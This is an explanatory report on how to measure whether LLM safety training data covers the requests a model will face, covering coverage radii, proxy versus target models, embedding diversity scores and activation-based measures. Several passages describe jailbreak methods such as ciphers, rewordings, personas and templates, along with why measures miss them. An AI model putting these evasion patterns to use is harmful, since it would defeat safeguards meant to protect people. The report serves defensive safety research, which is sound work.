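# Whose representation space should define coverage of safety training data

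## What it means for safety data to cover a distribution

After training to predict text from a vast, mixed corpus, a large language model can help with harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Developers therefore add safety training, the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert synthesis for policymakers, describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks to draw out harmful behavior, then train the model to refuse them.

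This kind of attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and that attackers keep finding new ones. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call one cause "mismatched generalization". Pretraining includes many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow a request in a form it was never taught to refuse.

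Coverage concerns whether a set of safety examples reaches the requests that a model will meet. In the simplest case, it can be checked against a list of prompts, without any geometry. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a "data-coverage problem" in a pipeline that generates refusals automatically. Its "drop set" contains the prompts that the model ought to refuse but for which the pipeline produced no verified refusal. Filling the drop set helps with prompts already on the list. For prompts that nobody has written down, a developer has to assume that training on one request carries over to requests near it, and has to define "near".

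### Representations, targets and proxies

Two texts are usually considered near each other when their representations are. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, computes a vector for every token, a list of often thousands of numbers. Researchers then reduce these to one vector per text. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) join the vectors from all layers end to end. For long mathematical solutions, they average over the tokens. For safety, they use only the position where the reply begins, because whether the model refuses or complies is largely determined there. Embedding models are a separate family, trained directly to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors.

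Two models can arrange the same texts in ways that differ by more than a change of coordinates. Kang and colleagues extracted the main axes of variation in how two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, represented the same pool of mathematical solutions. Symbolic calculus was at one end of the dominant axis in both models, but the other end was conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs in Llama and combinatorial proofs about game strategies in Qwen.

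The target model is the one that the developer trains on the safety data and whose failures matter. A proxy model is any other model that supplies the measurements in its place. Developers use proxies for several reasons. Training the full-size model on every candidate dataset would be the direct way to judge them, but it would be prohibitively expensive, so data teams at frontier companies routinely train small models instead, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* An outside team that studies a closed commercial model may also need a proxy, because it can send the model text and read the replies but cannot see its vectors. Timing is another reason, since safety data must exist before the safety-trained model does. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) also lists hardware limits, deployment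 needs and domain shifts as reasons why the model that selects data often differs from the model that is trained on it.

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) states, in roughly these terms, that a proxy must take little compute and agree with the target model. Only the compute requirement is easy to check. Wang and colleagues found that slightly increasing the learning rate (the size of each training step) reversed a small proxy's ranking of two pretraining datasets. With a very small learning rate, the proxy's ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with that of a carefully tuned model about eight times its size. These results concern pretraining and prediction loss rather than refusals, but they suggest that a proxy's ranking can depend as much on how one uses the proxy as on which proxy one picks.

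### The coverage radius and softer measures

Let f be a representation map, meaning the rule that gives each text its vector. Let S be the training set and T a set of test cases from the distribution of interest, and write d_f(t, s) for the distance between the vectors of a test case t and a training example s. The coverage radius is

r_f = max over t in T of [ min over s in S of d_f(t, s) ]

This radius is the largest distance from any test case to its nearest training example. It is the smallest radius at which balls around the training examples contain every test case. Climaco and Garcke (2023) call the same quantity the "fill distance" in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* and point out that it depends on the chosen metric. The radius has the subscript f because the same S and T can have a different radius under each representation.

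A single outlier can determine the maximum. If five test cases lie 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 from their nearest training examples, the radius is 2.0, although the mean distance is 0.52 and four of the five lie within 0.5. The mean and the share of cases within a fixed distance are less sensitive to outliers. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022) bases a selection method on the share within a fixed distance, choosing examples so that balls of one fixed size around them capture as much of the distribution as possible. It explicitly assumes a good embedding space, where distance tracks similarity of meaning. *DCoM* (2024) lets the ball size vary between examples. A coarser measure counts the clusters or harm categories that contain at least one training example. It is easy to report, but one example per category gives a perfect score, and a human-written list of categories is the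 same whichever model is the target.

The right summary for safety depends on who sends the requests. If ordinary users send them more or less at random, the mean or the share describes what the model will face. An attacker searches for failures and will use the case at 2.0 if the model fails there, so the radius matters more. But a single garbled string in T can determine the radius.

For safety data to cover a test prompt, the nearby training examples must also teach the right behavior. Safety data pair some prompts with refusals and others with answers, and a question about killing a frozen computer process may well sit close to a question about killing a person. If the training example nearest to a harmful prompt teaches the model to answer, a short distance is a reason for concern. Active learning researchers call this kind of agreement between neighbors purity. *DCoM* defines a ball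 as pure when everything inside it has the same correct label as the example at its center. A simple precaution is to measure the distance from harmful test cases only to training examples that teach refusal, as the two-model argument below does.

Coverage also differs from diversity, though people often report one when they mean the other. Diversity is a property of S alone, while coverage relates S to a named T. A collection of refusals about weapons in forty languages is diverse by most measures but covers a distribution of fraud requests badly, while a few hundred similar refusals about fraud might cover it well. Diversity and coverage do increase together in the common setting where a fixed number of examples is chosen from the same pool they have to cover. *Enhancing Treatment Effect Estimation via Active Learning* (2025), which applies covering to causal inference, gives the intuition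 that if two chosen examples coincide, one is wasted and the radius grows. This link disappears when the test distribution comes from a different source, as it does with future attacks.

### Why a small radius should help

The standard argument comes from active learning, the study of which unlabeled items are worth paying someone to label. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a core-set, a small subset of a large pool of images such that a classifier trained on the subset does about as well on the whole pool. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

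| average loss on the pool − average loss on the labeled set | ≤ δ (λ + μMC) + √( M² log(1/γ) / 2n )

Here δ is the coverage radius of the labeled set and n is the size of the pool. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an item and never exceeds M. The loss changes by at most λ per unit of distance. There are C classes, and the probability of each changes by at most μ per unit of distance.

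The proof bounds the loss on each unlabeled image by comparing the image with its nearest labeled neighbor, which is no more than δ away. By assumption, the trained classifier has zero loss on the neighbor. Moving from the neighbor to the image can raise the loss for any given label by at most λδ. The correct label may also change. Each class probability can shift by up to μδ and the loss is at most M, so over C classes this adds at most μMCδ. Averaging over the pool gives the first term. The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the labels, and it shrinks as the pool grows.

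The bound does not include the number of labeled examples. Adding a thousand examples in regions the set already reaches leaves δ, and therefore the guarantee, unchanged. Sener and Savarese turned this bound into a procedure that starts from a greedy rule, which repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything chosen so far and yields a radius at most twice the smallest possible. Climaco and Garcke later proved a worst-case version for models that predict a number. In their version, the largest expected error on unseen points is at most the radius times a constant built from the rates of change, plus terms for label noise and the largest training error.

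*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) tested how much the argument explains in practice, using small pools of handwritten digits. The bound is informative only if it falls below M, the maximum possible loss, and with fixed representations it never did. Even an improved bound without the factor C is informative only if the radius is smaller than the shortest distance between two images of different digits. On 2,000 images compared by raw pixels, the greedy rule reached a radius that small only after labeling 89.5 percent of them. The radius also didn't consistently rank selections by the gap it is supposed to control. On the same images, the greedy rule left a larger mean distance than random choice did, because it chose isolated, unusual images to label. Choosing examples to reduce the mean distance instead gave better accuracy than random choice.

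That is serious evidence against using the radius to predict average performance, at least for small image pools. In Climaco and Garcke's experiments, selecting for a small radius greatly reduced the largest error but did not reliably lower the average error. Since attackers look for the worst case, the radius is probably more useful for safety data than for digit recognition, though no particular value of it should be read as a guarantee.

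Equilbey also notes that the proof works for any measure of dissimilarity, and that changing the measure changes the radius and the rates λ and μ together. A radius of 0.1 in one space can be compared with a radius of 3.0 in another only if one knows how fast the model's errors vary with distance in each space.

### Carrying a radius from the proxy to the target

These theorems all work in a single space. The extension to two models in this subsection is an elementary derivation made for this report, not a published theorem.

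Take T to be harmful requests and S the training examples that teach refusal. Let r be the coverage radius in the proxy's space. Suppose that for every test case x and training example s,

target distance(x, s) ≤ K · proxy distance(x, s) + e

for some constants K and e. Geometers use a two-sided inequality of this shape to say that two spaces agree at large scale; only the upper side matters here. Now pick any test case and let s be its nearest training example according to the proxy. The proxy puts them at most r apart, so the target puts them at most K·r + e apart. The target may have some other training example that is closer still, which can only help. Hence the target's own radius is at most K·r + e.

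Let F(x) be the trained target's failure rate on x, the share of its sampled replies that comply with the request. If F changes by at most L per unit of target distance, then

F(x) ≤ (worst failure rate on the training set) + L (K·r + e)

The rate L is defined in the target's space because a language model computes its reply from its own vectors. The probabilities of the first token are a fixed, continuous function of the last layer's vector at the position where the reply begins, so two requests whose vectors nearly coincide there get nearly the same probabilities for each first token. The target doesn't compute its reply from a proxy's vectors, so the condition with K and e has to connect those vectors to the target's behavior.

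K mostly converts between the two spaces' units. If it is large, a developer can in principle compensate by collecting data until r is small. More data does not reduce e, however. Even if r is zero, so that every test case coincides with a training example in the proxy's space, an allowance of L·e remains. The constant e accounts for differences between requests that are present in the target's space but missing from the proxy's. If the proxy gives two requests the same vector and the target places them some distance apart, e must be at least that distance, whatever the value of K.

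In an example with invented numbers, the proxy represents only the topic of a request, while the target also represents its surface form (plain English, another language or a cipher). The training set pairs a plainly worded request for help with forging a prescription with a refusal. A test case asks for nearly the same thing in encoded text. The two requests are 0.1 apart in the proxy's space. In the target's space, the topic still contributes 0.1 but the form contributes 3.0, so the straight-line distance is about 3.0. With K = 1, the condition holds for this pair only if e is at least about 2.9.

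Let L be 0.3. Under the proxy's distance of 0.1, the failure rate on the encoded request can exceed the worst rate on the training set by at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Under the target's distance of 3.0, it can exceed that rate by at most 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.90. If the worst failure rate on the training set is 2 percent, the upper bound is 5 percent under the proxy's distance and 92 percent under the target's. The target may still refuse the encoded request every time, for reasons that neither distance measures, but its bound doesn't provide the reassurance that the proxy's seemed to offer.

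The same problem affects which examples a developer adds next. Suppose someone proposes adding an encoded request about forged prescriptions, paired with a refusal. In the target's representation space, this would reduce the distance from the encoded test case to its nearest training example from 3.0 to perhaps 0.1. But in the proxy's space the new example is a near-duplicate of one already in the set, so a greedy selection rule using that space would choose it last, and a filter that removes near-duplicates might delete it.

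In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models, all now some way behind the frontier, 370 harmful requests in the usual English wording and in four rewordings meant to preserve the intent. Depending on the model, 5 to 13 percent of the requests got a safe response in the usual wording but an unsafe one in at least one rewording. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model, and some made models safer, so risk does not simply rise along one dimension of surface form.

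Proxies also err in the opposite direction, by separating texts that the target represents similarly. Kang and colleagues found that families of jailbreaks with quite different wording overlapped substantially in a model's activations. This kind of error makes the proxy's radius larger than necessary, so the developer spends money collecting examples that the target did not require, but it does not reduce safety.

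An average can hide a large e. If each test case has its own gap instead of sharing the worst one, the same derivation bounds the average failure rate by the worst training failure plus L times the sum of the mean gap and K times the mean proxy distance. If 1 percent of requests have the gap of 2.9 from the example and the rest have none, the mean gap is 0.029, which adds less than one percentage point to the bound, even though the encoded requests are as exposed as before. Measured agreement between two models' distances is usually an average over many pairs of texts, so a high score can coexist with a large gap on the few pairs that an attacker would look for.

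### Moving spaces and unknown attacks

Even a developer with full access to the target cannot measure the right distances before safety training. The failure rates in the bound are those of the trained target, so the distances should come from the trained target too, and training on the safety data changes the target's representations. Sener and Savarese took distances from the final layer of their own network and retrained it from scratch after each round of labeling, so they chose each new batch in a new space. A safety team that measures coverage once, before training, is using the untrained target as a proxy for the trained one, and this proxy has its own K and e. The gap between the two may be large, since safety training is meant to change how the model treats harmful requests. The change could help the developer if training moves encoded requests closer to plain ones, but nobody can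 tell from the vectors beforehand whether it will.

The other difficulty is that every quantity in this section takes the set of test cases T as given, and for safety the cases of most interest are attacks that do not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that safeguards are improving but that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, compares four leading models under several hundred thousand automatically assembled attack prompts. Two of the models yielded no universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI declined to call those two secure because the result covers only the attacks it ran. Similarly, a small coverage radius, even in the target's own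 space, applies only to the requests in T, and an attacker has good reason to try others.

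## Coverage measured with a general text-embedding model

The easiest proxy to obtain is a general embedding model, which someone else has already trained for search, clustering and similar work. Training starts from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase or a question and its answer. The model embeds a batch of pairs at a time. For a text a with partner p, a typical loss is

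loss(a) = − log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ over b of exp(cos(a, b)/τ) ]

where b runs over p and the other texts in the batch. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and τ is a small constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Training turns a's vector toward p's and away from the rest.

The information the vectors retain therefore depends on the pairs. The model learns to represent features that both members of a pair share, because these help pick p out of the batch, and to discount features that differ, because these make p harder to pick out. When the pairs are paraphrases, the vectors keep the subject matter and less of the wording and spelling.

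*Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven embedding models whose training pairs came from quite different sources. SBERT-all learned from 1.17 billion pairs. Unsup-SimCSE needs no labeled pairs, because it embeds each sentence twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off and treats the two results as a pair. Supervised SimCSE learns to pull together sentences where one follows logically from the other and to push apart sentences that contradict each other. None of these training objectives refers to harm or involves the target model.

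### From vectors to a score

The simplest summary of a set of prompts is the mean pairwise cosine distance, 1 − cos averaged over pairs. *AutoRed* (2025), which generates adversarial prompts automatically, reports it for pairs of generated prompts and for generated prompts paired with their seeds.

Greedy k-center selection, the farthest-first rule that Sener and Savarese started from, uses the distances to choose prompts. Suppose a pool contains two near-identical fraud requests 0.05 apart, one request about weapons and one about poisons. Selection starts with the first fraud request. The weapons request is 0.7 away and the poisons request is 0.6 away, so the rule adds the weapons request. The poisons request is now 0.3 from its nearest pick and the second fraud request is 0.05 from its nearest pick, so the rule adds the poisons request next. After three picks, the coverage radius over the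 pool is 0.05. Straight-line distance would give the same choices if all vectors have length 1, because its square is then 2(1 − cos).

Cluster counts are a coarser measure. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) embedded the prompts of several safety benchmarks, found six clusters of harm and compared how each benchmark's prompts were distributed among them. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous science requests, plotted embeddings from the model all-mpnet-base-v2 in two dimensions and inferred that its prompts were more diverse than those of two older benchmarks because they covered a broader area. That area is weak evidence, since the plotting method, t-SNE, mostly preserves which points are neighbors and distorts larger distances.

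Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population's species proportions gives an effective number of species. Prompts don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi score starts from similarities. For n prompts, let K be the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of prompts i and j, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n are never negative and sum to 1, so they can stand in for species proportions:

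Vendi score = exp( − Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. For three mutually unrelated prompts, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all three eigenvalues of K/3 are 1/3, the entropy is log 3, and the score is 3. If two of the prompts are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is about 0.64 and the score about 1.89, which is less than 2 because one of the two distinct prompts appears twice and the other once.

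The Vendi score detects repetition that mean pairwise distance can miss. Suppose a dataset contains ten copies each of 100 unrelated requests. Only 9 of the other 999 prompts match any given prompt, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.99, almost the same as for 1,000 unrelated prompts, but the Vendi score is 100. Friedman and Dieng found a real example among programs that generate molecules. Mean distance ranked one program among the most diverse, while the Vendi score ranked it last because its output contained clusters of duplicates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that are more sensitive to rare items or to duplicates.

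With cosine similarity, the score cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding. The widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 384, so fifty thousand safety prompts can score at most 384, however varied they are. The score also depends only on the set being measured, so random noise can score highly, as Friedman and Dieng warn. Researchers can also compute the score on gradients instead of embeddings, which a later section covers.

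### Diversity scores and attack success

These measures are used mostly in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. *MTSA* (2025), a method for safety training on multi-turn conversations, averages embedding diversity with a score that is higher when prompts share fewer word sequences. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) calls both kinds of score popular definitions of diversity and argues for rewarding variety in the attackers' goals instead.

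In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested what the scores respond to. Their token diversity measures word overlap. Their sentence diversity is 1 minus the mean cosine similarity between a prompt and its k nearest neighbors in the set. They added a topic diversity, which applies the same formula to vectors from safety guards, language models trained to classify harmful content. These vectors are computed on the prompt together with the target's response. They built sets of prompts in which only the harmful topic varied, only the surrounding template varied, or both did.

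| Source of vectors | One template, several topics | Several templates, one topic | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 0.21–0.27 | 0.26–0.50 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-Guard-3-1B | 0.11–0.15 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.16 |
| DuoGuard-1.5B | 0.11–0.15 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.12–0.26 | 0.14–0.19 | 0.29 |

Diversity measured with sentence embeddings was higher when the template varied than when the topic did, which is a problem for reading the score as a count of distinct harms. Ding and colleagues conclude that guard models suit the purpose better, but only the LLaMA-Guard results clearly support this. With DuoGuard, one single-topic set scored higher than every set that combined one template with several topics. The text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, failed a simpler test because it did not give the highest score to a mixture of all harm categories.

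LLaMA-Guard's insensitivity to templates is useful for counting topics, but it would be a flaw in a coverage measure if the target's failures depend on the template. In the two-model bound, a space that discards templates has a large e for such a target.

Across ten attack methods and seven target models, Ding and colleagues found no clear link between token or sentence diversity and attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. Against GPT-4o, a set of prompts collected from the web had a sentence diversity of 0.60 and succeeded 0.7 percent of the time, while the automated method CRT had a sentence diversity of 0.45 and succeeded 82 percent of the time. Topic diversity tended to fall as success rose. Prompts from methods that optimize for success kept returning to a few themes that worked, such as stories about hackers or assassins.

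This finding doesn't show that diverse safety data are useless. There is no obvious reason for variety within a set of attacks to raise their average success, and attack success doesn't measure what a model learns from training on the prompts. Ding and colleagues tested training directly by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on a mixture in which a third of the examples paired adversarial prompts with refusals. Prompts from their topic-diverse method raised the refusal rate on two outside test sets by an average of 25 percent over prompts from a rival method. However, the two sets of prompts differed in more than topic diversity, and GPT-2 is very different from current models. Evidence from other kinds of training is also inconclusive. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), datasets of reasoning traces with higher Vendi scores tended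 to produce better models, but not consistently.

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, brought the target's behavior into the measure. Their system rewrites harmful seed prompts in the manner of a persona, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. For each prompt that succeeds, they find the failed prompt whose embedding is nearest and subtract:

attack embedding = Em(successful prompt) − Em(nearest failed prompt)

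Em is the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedding. The difference is meant to isolate the smallest change in meaning that turns a refusal into an unsafe answer. The average distance between these differences measures how many kinds of change work. On GPT-4o, a "historical revisionist" persona lowered word-overlap diversity from 0.61 to 0.51 but slightly raised the distance between attack embeddings, from 0.92 to 0.96. A set of attacks can therefore repeat vocabulary and still contain varied changes, at least as measured by this encoder.

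*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six target models. On average, the same persona raised attack success from 15 to 26 percent, while embedding distance rose only from 0.92 to 0.94. On Qwen2.5-72B, one variant produced prompts that nearly repeated one another, with a distance of 0.38 compared with 0.93 for the baseline, yet they succeeded about twice as often as the baseline's.

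Designing coverage around the boundary between refusal and compliance seems right to me, but the encoder still determines both which example counts as a neighbor and how it differs from the original example.

If the embedding model assigns nearly the same vector to two prompts that the target model treats differently, the difference between the vectors is close to zero, so the most informative contrast in the data adds almost nothing to the coverage score.

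### Surface form, length and language

*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a filter that classifies prompts by their embeddings from the BGE model family, reports that adding meaningless text to a harmful request barely moves its embedding, because the request itself dominates. Wrapping the request in a harmless-looking frame does move the embedding, to a region between the harmful and harmless clusters. Insensitivity to added noise helps a filter, but it makes a coverage measure count a plain request and its noisy variant as one case, even if the target model refuses the first and answers the second.

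Text length also distorts the scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compared the same online comments at different lengths. Their average cosine similarity under BGE rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the texts got longer, although the authors and topics stayed the same. A dataset of long prompts can therefore look less diverse than a dataset of short ones just because its prompts are longer. The paper also tested a common correction, subtracting the average vector, on another model. The scores still depended on length, but in a different way.

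*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes much of the trouble with embedding long texts to mixing many topics in one vector, and finds that long texts on a steady subject are less affected. A harmful request inside a long, unrelated story is such a mixture. Encoders also have a maximum input length, which *Jina Embeddings 2* (2023) aimed to extend. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drops everything after 256 word pieces, so a request that comes later doesn't affect the vector.

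With encoded text, the proxy probably separates requests that belong together, whereas in the forged-prescription example it merged plain and encoded requests. An encoder trained on few ciphers has little basis for placing an encoded message near its plain version, and may group encoded texts by their appearance. Greedy k-center would then pick an encoded example early, as an outlier, and after that treat encoded requests on every other subject as covered.

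Target models can also react to a prompt's appearance rather than its meaning. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four models on encoded prompts. They refused nearly all the harmful ones, but on three of the four, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank significantly. If a target reacts to the encoding itself, grouping prompts by appearance might happen to match its behavior, but a good score would then hide the model's refusals of harmless requests.

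An encoder whose vocabulary lacks a script may replace every word in that script with the same placeholder, which gives unrelated requests nearly identical vectors. A multilingual encoder trained on translated pairs tends to place a request next to its translations. An English refusal then appears to cover the same request in every language the encoder supports, even if the target model hasn't learned to refuse in those languages.

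### Harmful and harmless requests on one topic

Kim and colleagues tested whether encoders separate requests that differ mainly in whether a model should answer them. They used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and matched each with a harmful counterpart. Since some encoders give even random pairs a high cosine, they rescaled it:

normalized cosine = (cosine − mean cosine of random pairs) / (1 − mean cosine of random pairs)

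After rescaling, a random pair averages 0 and an identical pair scores 1. Words with two meanings, such as "kill" applied to a computer process or a person, caused relatively little trouble, averaging 0.42 across the encoders. Differences in context were harder to detect, at 0.59. Most encoders gave similar vectors to a question about stealing a car and the same question about a car in the game GTA 4. Historical questions were hardest, at 0.64. The question of why Hitler attacked Poland was represented similarly to the question of why he was right to attack it.

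In a second test, GPT-4 produced five harmless versions of each of 939 harmful prompts by changing a few words. The average normalized cosine between a harmful prompt and its closest harmless version ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across encoders. Larger versions of one model family did better, but supervised training on logical inference did not help. Encoders that did well on general embedding benchmarks did not always group harmful prompts by type of harm. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did worse at this than a model with 110 million parameters. All the prompts were short, simple and in English, so the results provide little evidence about elaborate jailbreaks.

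More recently, *Reflex-Guard* found that BGE embeddings separate harmful from harmless prompts well enough to support a classifier. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a classifier can learn to rely on the few directions that carry information about harm, whereas cosine distance gives those directions no special weight. Two prompts can therefore be close overall and still fall on opposite sides of a classifier's boundary. A nearest-neighbor coverage measure does not use that boundary unless someone builds it in.

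Training a model for its task helps more than making it larger. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), every classifier tested detected harmful intent better with a compact retrieval model trained to match texts by intent than with much larger general embedding models. The guardrail in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which was trained specifically on safety, has only 86 million parameters and reached an F1 score (which balances missed harms against false alarms) of 85.56 out of 100 on XSTest.

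Even if a general encoder separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, its embeddings would not reflect which model is being trained. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. Of the prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 3.5 percent drew one from all seven. A general encoder assigns each prompt the same vector whichever model receives it, so the vectors alone cannot show which of the seven needs more training data in a given region.

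### Cost, access and comparison

Despite these faults, a general encoder is often a sensible first tool. A small one can embed a large dataset on ordinary hardware, and Friedman and Dieng show that with embeddings, the computation needed for the Vendi score grows only in proportion to the number of prompts. The encoder requires no access to the target, and it is well suited to finding exact duplicates and subjects entirely missing from a dataset. Its vectors also stay fixed while the target trains, so a developer can compare this year's dataset with last year's on the same scale.

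Laboratories can compare scores in the same way without sharing model weights, provided they use the same encoder. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) sets this condition for its own Vendi comparisons. The condition matters because encoders differ in the similarity they assign to unrelated texts. Kim and colleagues reported an average cosine for random pairs of 0.09 under SBERT-all and 0.72 under ST5-Base. Three unrelated prompts whose pairwise cosines equal those averages would have a Vendi score of about 2.98 under SBERT-all and 1.84 under ST5-Base. The ST5-Base score is lower than the 1.89 for two identical prompts and one unrelated prompt in the earlier example. Rescaling the cosines removes the difference in averages, but laboratories would still have to agree on the sample of random prompts that sets the zero point and on how to handle texts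 too long for the encoder.

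## Coverage measured in a language model's activations

A developer with access to a language model's weights can measure coverage using the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the vectors it computes as it processes a prompt, instead of a general encoder's vectors. The target model's own activations are the natural choice because it computes its replies from them. In practice, researchers often use another language model's activations, usually because tools for interpreting that model already exist. That model is then a proxy for the target, as a general encoder is.

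### From neurons to safety directions

The idea of counting what a set of inputs activates comes from software testing, where programmers record what share of a program's lines their tests execute. A test can't expose a fault in a line it doesn't run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) extended this to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues later reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that raising neuron coverage tended to produce test sets with fewer detected defects and less natural-looking inputs.

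For language models, the measure has a more basic problem. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, applied five neuron-level measures to three older chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. The starting set of harmful prompts already activated 99 to 100 percent of the neurons, so a better set could not score noticeably higher on that measure. Some of the other four measures had room to rise, but their increases did not reflect better coverage of safety. On prompts from the benchmark ORBench-Toxic, adding harmless prompts to the set raised the average of the five measures by 43 percent, while adding the same number of successful jailbreaks raised it by 13 percent. Harmless prompts raise the average because most of what neurons respond to has nothing to do with safety.

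RACC, short for representation-aware coverage criteria, replaces neurons with a few directions. The method first runs about 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, through the model and collects their activations at four middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 perpendicular directions along which these activations vary most. For a new prompt x with activation h(x), the activation of direction j is

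f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where v_j is the direction and μ is the calibration set's average activation. On Vicuna, requests about making weapons scored highest on one direction and requests about self-harm on another. Six criteria turn these numbers into coverage scores, each a share of the items that a test set could reach:

| Criterion | What a test set has to reach |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions that some prompt activates above a threshold |
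| Top-K feature coverage | Directions that rank among the two strongest for some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Bands of activation strength, ten for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | 32 clusters of calibration prompts |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with some prompt assigned to them that lies far from the center |

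On ORBench-Toxic, Wei, Zhang and colleagues raised the average of the six by 18 percent when they added successful jailbreaks. Adding ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 11 percent, paraphrases of prompts already in the set by 7 percent, and harmless prompts by 3 percent. The order was the same on a second benchmark, SorryBench, but the jailbreaks' lead there was small, and on Vicuna they had no lead.

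The scores are also somewhat related to whether attacks succeed. When a pool of attacks, 70 percent of which had failed, was ranked by RACC's combined scores, the top half contained 110 to 115 successful attacks, compared with an average of 89 for the neuron-level criteria. On Llama-2, the three criteria based on clusters and pairs did little better than the neuron-level ones, with 74 successes compared with 72.

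RACC grades test sets rather than training data, and it always uses the activations of the model under test, so these experiments provide no evidence about proxies. They do illustrate how a coverage measure can leave out relevant cases even when it uses the target's own activations. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a request can be enough to turn a safe response into an unsafe one, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues designed RACC to give no credit for paraphrases, on the view that they test nothing new. A developer who wants training data to cover rewordings that change the response needs a measure that gives credit for them.

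The calibration set can also hide differences. If all 100 prompts are plain English requests, principal component analysis may not keep a direction that separates plain from encoded text. The target might represent an encoded request about forged prescriptions far from the plain version, but the 64 directions could still place the two together. In the two-model bound, the reduced space would then have a large e relative to the same model's full activations.

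### Sparse autoencoders

A hundred calibration prompts can yield at most 99 directions of variation, and principal component analysis forces them to be perpendicular. Language models seem to represent many more concepts than that, spreading each one over many neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes an activation x, a list of d numbers, and computes a much longer list z of k feature values, from which it rebuilds the original:

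z = ReLU(xW),  x̂ = zWᵀ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Training adjusts W to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total size of the feature values, which drives most of them to zero. The SAE therefore represents each activation with a few of its many features, and these features often correspond to something a person can name.

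In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE that expands the 4,096 numbers at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 65,536 features and keeps only the 20 strongest for each token. Training took about four and a half hours on four H100 chips. The features have no names, so an inexpensive language model, GPT-4o mini, read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and summarized what they had in common. One feature responded to questions about robbery and burglary, and another to the word "According".

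The SAE gives feature i a separate value at each token. The prompt's value for that feature is the highest of these, and the prompt counts as containing the feature if that value exceeds a threshold δ. Measuring coverage then means counting the features that appear in at least one prompt in the data.

A coverage radius is small only if each test prompt as a whole lies near some training example, whereas feature counting counts the parts of a prompt separately. If one training example is a plain request about fraud and another is a harmless message in cipher, the data contain both a fraud feature and a cipher feature, supposing the SAE has them. An encoded request about fraud then adds no new features. A developer would want to know whether a model that has learned to refuse the first example and answer the second will refuse the encoded fraud request. RACC's pairwise criterion is one way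 to count combinations, but the SAE methods below count single features.

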